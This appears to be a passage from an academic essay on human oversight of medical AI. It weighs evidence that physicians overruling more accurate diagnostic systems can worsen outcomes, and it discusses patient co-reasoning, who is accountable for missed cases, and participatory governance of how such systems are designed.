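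*Critique of impure reason*, a review of the field, found that few studies examine how medical models arrive at their answers and that evaluations tend to score accuracy, often on medical exam questions. Accuracy is a poor guide to a model's reasoning because a model may reach the right diagnosis without offering evidence from clinical guidelines or considering the alternatives, as *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* points out.

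*Medical reasoning in LLMs* (2025) goes further by comparing the steps the model DeepSeek R1 writes out with the reasoning of medical experts. The comparison can show whether the steps are medically sound, but not whether they produced the answer. A 2026 trade press article, *Human AI dyads need new evaluation models*, notes that a model's output can resemble a clinician's reasoning while having different causes. A more direct test would be to change the finding described as decisive in the steps and see whether the model's answer changes.

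According to O'Neill, a claim is justified if it stands up to challenge, and its origin matters less. Suppose a model recommends a clot-dissolving drug and gives the reason that the scan shows no bleeding. The physician can check the scan and the guideline, and the reason may be good even if something else produced the recommendation. BMJ similarly suggests giving more weight to AMIE's grounding in guidelines, which people can verify and contest, than to the appearance of deliberation. But if the stated reason did not produce the recommendation, the physician cannot use it to predict when the model will go wrong.

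Being a partner takes more than supplying arguments. In *A Knower Without a Voice*, Gilmore-Szott and Dougherty (2024) discuss co-reasoning with machine learning, starting from the consensus that professionals should combine their knowledge with their patients'. Starke and colleagues deny that an AI system can be a partner in this sense, arguing that it cannot have knowledge, consciousness or moral agency. That claim is contested, and a model that revises its answer after a good objection does at least some of what a listener does.

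An AI system's manner is weak evidence of whether it cares about the patient. In *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, Zohny, Allen and colleagues used GPT-4 to imitate several styles of doctor-patient communication so that patients could pick the one they preferred. A model that can sound concerned on request may sound the same whether or not it cares. Alvarado and Morar (2024) discuss human reasoning and machine learning in terms of caring in *The Incommensurability of Caring*. Caring matters to co-reasoning because a physician who cares what happens to her patient has a motive to keep testing her reasons after she has given them.

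There is also a practical objection, whatever a model knows or feels. Jurors in the stroke case asked who would be responsible if an opaque system made a fatal mistake. A fluent explanation from a language model does not settle that question, because a physician or hospital still has to take responsibility for the treatment.

A model could still help people reason with one another. Starke and colleagues propose systems that prompt physicians to justify their judgments, point out missing data, and indicate when a recommendation also requires the patient's own experience. In the kidney case, such a system might flag that it has no information about how the patient is coping with dialysis, and the physician would then have to ask her.

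## When the system does better than the physician

In the opioid and stroke cases, the physician could get information that the system lacked. In *What Do We Do with Physicians When Autonomous AI-Enabled Workflow is Better*, Abramoff and Char (2024) take up a harder case, in which patients do better when the software works alone. Their commentary starts from the rising cost of clinical labor and a shortage of providers at all levels. If software does part of the work better, insisting on a physician may be expensive and bad for patients.

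Eye screening for people with diabetes is a good example. Diabetes can damage the retina before patients notice any change in their sight, so clinics regularly photograph their eyes. An automated system makes the referrals without an eye doctor looking at the photographs. The US Food and Drug Administration authorized the first such system, IDx-DR, in 2018. Abramoff, an ophthalmologist, founded the company that developed it.

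Suppose the system makes fewer mistakes than the specialists who used to grade the photographs. It is then no longer obvious that a physician should confirm each result, even though the demand for a human in the loop seems to require it.

### How a human check can make things worse

In an invented example, the system sorts 1,000 patients into "refer" and "do not refer" and gets 900 right. A physician working alone would get 800 right. She instead reviews the system's results and overrules 100 of them, 30 rightly and 70 wrongly. Together they get 860 right, which is better than the physician alone but worse than the system alone.

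Because the physician is less accurate overall, the system must be right in most of their disagreements. She improves the results only if she can tell which disagreements she is right about and overrule the system in those.

People often can't do this. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. Pairing the two improved the results when people had outperformed the AI, but adding a person when the AI had been better made the results significantly worse than the AI's own, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone.

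These findings contradict what *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) calls the "fundamental theorem of informatics", that a human and a computer together will outperform either alone. The same article points out that many participants in recent studies had never used an advanced generative AI system. With training, physicians might get better at choosing when to overrule such a system.

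Physicians would have to avoid both automation bias, which leads them to accept wrong results, and "algorithm aversion", which leads them to reject right ones even after being told that the system is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject have found algorithm aversion, and it is strongest among highly trained experts.

### The dispute over autonomous care

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026), Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla make a much broader argument against human checks. They say AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians, whether or not they use AI, in five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. They expect autonomous AI to be ready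 for some clinical work by 2030.

Two of the four have a commercial interest in this conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

The most direct evidence on human checks comes from a comparison in which GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, while physicians using GPT-4 scored 76%. But epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) points out that nearly all the data come from written cases and simulated tasks. Emanuel and his co-authors also make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. Radiologists were among the first to adopt these systems, so long use of AI in a specialty does not by itself show that its physicians have become unnecessary.

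Some of the evidence comes from real patients. In a 2023 randomized trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted it.

Microsoft published more evidence in October, in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) and a paper in *Science*. Its system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, order tests and debate the results. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time. Physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without them, according to Park Jeong-min's *Better Than Doctors* (2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

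Park also reports an objection from TechCrunch, a technology news site, that the physicians in the comparison were internists and general practitioners, whereas hospitals would usually give such hard cases to specialists or a team. The study therefore doesn't show whether a hospital's specialists would do worse than the system. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study also did not establish whether patients would fare better. Microsoft plans to study the system with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

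Robert Wachter, who ranks AI-aided physicians above AI-only care in his book *A Giant Leap*, accepts part of the JAMA argument. He says that when AI is given a curated set of facts, it will often outperform physicians, who may sometimes get in the way. But patients usually don't know which facts matter. He cites an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case to it than when it received a written summary.

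In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), a post that Wachter published, Emanuel and Baker-Butler respond that the laypeople were describing someone else's case, so "the worst headache" of a person's life could become "a bad headache". They also cite a study of 461 real visits in which an AI questioned patients online and recommended treatment. Physicians who saw the same patients made worse recommendations, even though they had access to the AI's.

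The 461 visits are better evidence than the written cases, because the AI had to gather the facts itself. But they test only the quality of the recommendations. Wachter also objects that physicians do more than diagnose and choose treatments. He compares them to a hotel doorman, whose other services the hotel may notice only after replacing him with an automatic door. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman causes no deaths, while physicians make the wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year.

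This answer assumes a hospital can keep the physician's other services only by letting her overrule the system's diagnosis. But an eye clinic could let the system decide who needs a referral and still have a physician discuss the decision with the patient.

Sumant Ranji, a physician, raises a different problem in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. Efforts to improve health care have repeatedly shown that doing better on a measurable task doesn't always make patients healthier. He describes a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which a language model improved clinicians' records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed. The model was assisting clinicians, so AI alone might have had a different result. The trial still shows why a hospital should measure patients' health as well as accuracy before it removes physicians from a task.

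### What a correct diagnosis leaves open

Suppose the system correctly refers a woman of 80 to an eye specialist. She looks after her husband, the hospital is two hours away, and her sight seems fine to her. She asks what could happen if she waits three months, and how often the system refers people who turn out to be healthy. The physician can answer without questioning the system's result, and might also learn that the patient would go if someone could stay with her husband.

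This conversation is still co-reasoning, because the patient's answers may change what the physician thinks she should do. In an accuracy study, the case would end when the system made the referral.

In an October commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue that AI may identify a patient's condition, but deciding what to do next means choosing which risks she should accept (reported in Barney, 2026, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*). Clinical trials may not have included people like her, or may have measured outcomes that matter little to her. Good care can therefore mean departing from the technically correct answer.

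This argument supports the conversation but not the confirmation step. O'Neill's reasoning about consent and substandard care implies that a good conversation does not make up for a patient's loss of sight. If a physician's review of the photographs leads to more missed disease, Salloch and Eriksen have reason, by their own standard, to drop the review.

That would limit one of their arguments. They hope a patient's questions will lead the physician to consult her own judgment instead of accepting the system's output. This helps when she has independent information, such as what an opioid prescription was for. When she has only the same photograph as a more accurate system, her own judgment may lead her to change a correct result. She should be able to tell the patient that she is relying on the system because tests have shown it to be better at this task. That is an independent reason to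 rely on it, even though she hasn't graded the photograph herself.

Handing over the grading could also leave physicians more time to talk with patients. Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, argues that AI could help restore the relationship between patients and doctors by relieving doctors of data work and screen time. But a clinic that adopts the system because it is short of staff may use the time to see more patients.

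### Who answers for a missed case

Every system will miss some cases. Parsons and Rodman think the clinician's lasting role is to answer for decisions, because someone who will have to answer for a result weighs the options differently. The AMA, the largest association of American physicians, argues similarly in its AI framework that patients will continue to rely on physicians for "accountability that technology alone cannot" provide. Questions about who would be liable for AI errors remain largely unaddressed in the United States, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*.

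A physician may also have to answer for something she could not control. Ranisch (2024), in *Scapegoat-in-the-Loop?*, raises the concern that keeping a human in control of medical AI could lead people to hold the wrong person responsible. Suppose the eye clinic requires a physician to sign 200 automated results a day. She has no time to examine the photographs, and the clinic has told her that overruling the system usually makes things worse. When the system misses a case, the clinic can blame her because she signed the result, even though her signature did not make patients any safer.

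Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler (2024), in *Percentages and reasons*, observe that the physician is supposed to receive an explanation of the AI's output and also bear the ultimate responsibility. If nobody can give her a useful explanation, it becomes harder to justify holding her ultimately responsible.

In their 2026 conference abstract *Meaningful Responsibilisation*, Wiliński and Ranisch set two conditions for holding physicians responsible. Physicians must be in a position to know what they need to know to fulfill their duties, and strict standards must define what those duties are and where they end. Otherwise, Wiliński and Ranisch warn, hospitals may scapegoat staff or assign responsibility almost at random. The physician with 200 results to sign clearly does not meet the first condition.

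Two experiments suggest that the public may blame such a person anyway. For *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), researchers gave participants a story about an AI system that wrongly classified a hospital patient, who then died. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

In the first experiment, with 260 participants, the nurse had to authorize the system's decisions, could intervene when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. Participants rated the nurse about the same in the first two arrangements but very differently in the third. Cohen's *d*, which measures the size of a difference, was above 1.39, and 0.8 counts as large. Ratings of the IT staff and board also differed in the third, but by less. The AI system's rating hardly changed.

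Lawyers and scholars stress the difference between authorizing each decision and stepping in when necessary, but these participants largely ignored it. If a hospital changes its rules so that staff only supervise the system, the public may therefore blame the staff about as much as before.

The second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied how well the hospital had set up human control. In the better version, the system reliably responded to the reasons that the people in charge would consider decisive, and its behavior could be traced to someone who understood its capabilities and likely effects. When these conditions were missing, participants shifted blame toward the IT staff and the board, but the nurse's rating did not change significantly.

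The shifts were fairly small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in the IT staff's ratings and 3% in the board's, after allowing for the experiment's other factors. But a badly designed system did not reduce the blame on the nurse operating it, which supports Ranisch's concern. The experiments show whom laypeople blame after reading a story, which may differ from what a court would decide or what is fair.

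The stories also did not vary whether anyone had discussed the system's result with the patient. Such a discussion might reduce the blame on a nurse or physician because she had been open about the system's limits, or increase it because she had presented the result as something to act on. Salloch and Eriksen's distinction between being answerable and being liable protects patients who take part in co-reasoning. Physicians may need similar protection if hospitals want them to speak frankly about systems they did not design.

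Parsons and Rodman themselves say that a clinician owns a decision only if she "still reasons about the decision and holds a stake in its outcome." By that standard, it would be fairer for the eye clinic's physician to answer for what she told the patient and the plan they made, and for the developer and the clinic to answer for a grading error that she had no realistic chance of catching. She would still have some responsibility for using the system at all. Salloch and Eriksen say that clinicians "implicitly or explicitly vouch for the tools they use", including the trade-offs built into them. But she can vouch for a tool only if its developer or the clinic has given her evidence that it works.

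### Influence before the consultation

Designers fix some of those trade-offs before any patient arrives. Suppose they can choose between two settings for the eye system. One finds 95 of every 100 people with serious disease but wrongly refers 200 healthy people. The other finds 85 and wrongly refers 80. When a patient asks about her referral, neither she nor the physician can change that choice.

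Several commentators look for human involvement at this earlier stage. *Co-reasoning by Humans in the Loop as a Goal for Designers* (Guth, 2024) makes co-reasoning an aim for the people who build the algorithms. *Early AI Lifecycle Co-Reasoning* (Pacia, Ravitsky and colleagues, 2024) proposes introducing it early in a system's life through integrated and diverse research teams. *A Holistic, Multi-Level, and Integrative Ethical Approach* (Ho, Brake and colleagues, 2024) also addresses development, starting from calls to involve humans in designing these systems.

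The feedback to designers that Salloch and Eriksen ask for in *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* already allows for this. In radiology and pathology, for example, clinicians and patients could both describe how they deal with inconclusive results. Salloch and Eriksen also draw on a "collaborative" approach to AI ethics, in which doctors tell designers how accurate a system must be for a particular task and when speed matters more than accuracy. They want patients to join that exchange. For the eye system, patients could explain how much an unnecessary referral burdens them, which the designers might otherwise underestimate.

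Feedback has less effect if the designers are free to ignore it. Griffen and Owens (2024), in *From "Human in the Loop" to a Participatory System of Governance*, agree with Salloch and Eriksen that the usual account of humans in the loop needs critical analysis, and propose participatory governance. Zheng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-in-Power*, emphasize people's power rather than their presence. For example, a patient panel that can advise on the eye system's setting but can't reject it has little more control than a physician who can only click "accept".

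Salloch and Eriksen's proposal for representative bodies in hospitals would partly achieve shared governance. They take it from a paper by Amitabha Palmer and David Schwan, and Palmer also co-wrote Ho and colleagues' commentary. The proposal covers whether and how a hospital should use a system, so a hospital body could choose between two eye systems with different error rates. But Salloch and Eriksen do not specify whether the body's decisions would bind the hospital's managers.

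Regulators can impose binding rules on both managers and developers. Stevens and Zawati (2024), in *Transparency, Evaluation and Going From "Ethics-Washing" to Enforceable Regulation*, see significant potential for machine learning in medicine but call for rules that authorities can enforce. The target article also mentions the fear of "ethics-washing", in which companies adopt ethics codes that have little practical effect and so discourage lawmakers from regulating them. For instance, a regulator could require the developer to publish how often the eye system misses disease in people over 75, which would give the physician something definite to tell her 80-year-old patient.

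None of these arrangements could have revealed that this patient has nobody to look after her husband. And if nobody had tested the system on people her age, even the best conversation with her physician would not reveal that it works badly for them. Patients therefore need a say both in how a system works and in what happens after it produces a result.

*Some Extensions of the Loop*, Salloch and Eriksen's December 2024 reply to the commentaries, opens with Sutton and colleagues' definition of a clinical decision support system as "intended to improve healthcare delivery by enhancing medical decisions". An autonomous eye system fits this definition poorly when it decides who needs a referral, because it replaces a physician's decision. It fits better once the physician and patient use the result to decide what to do next.
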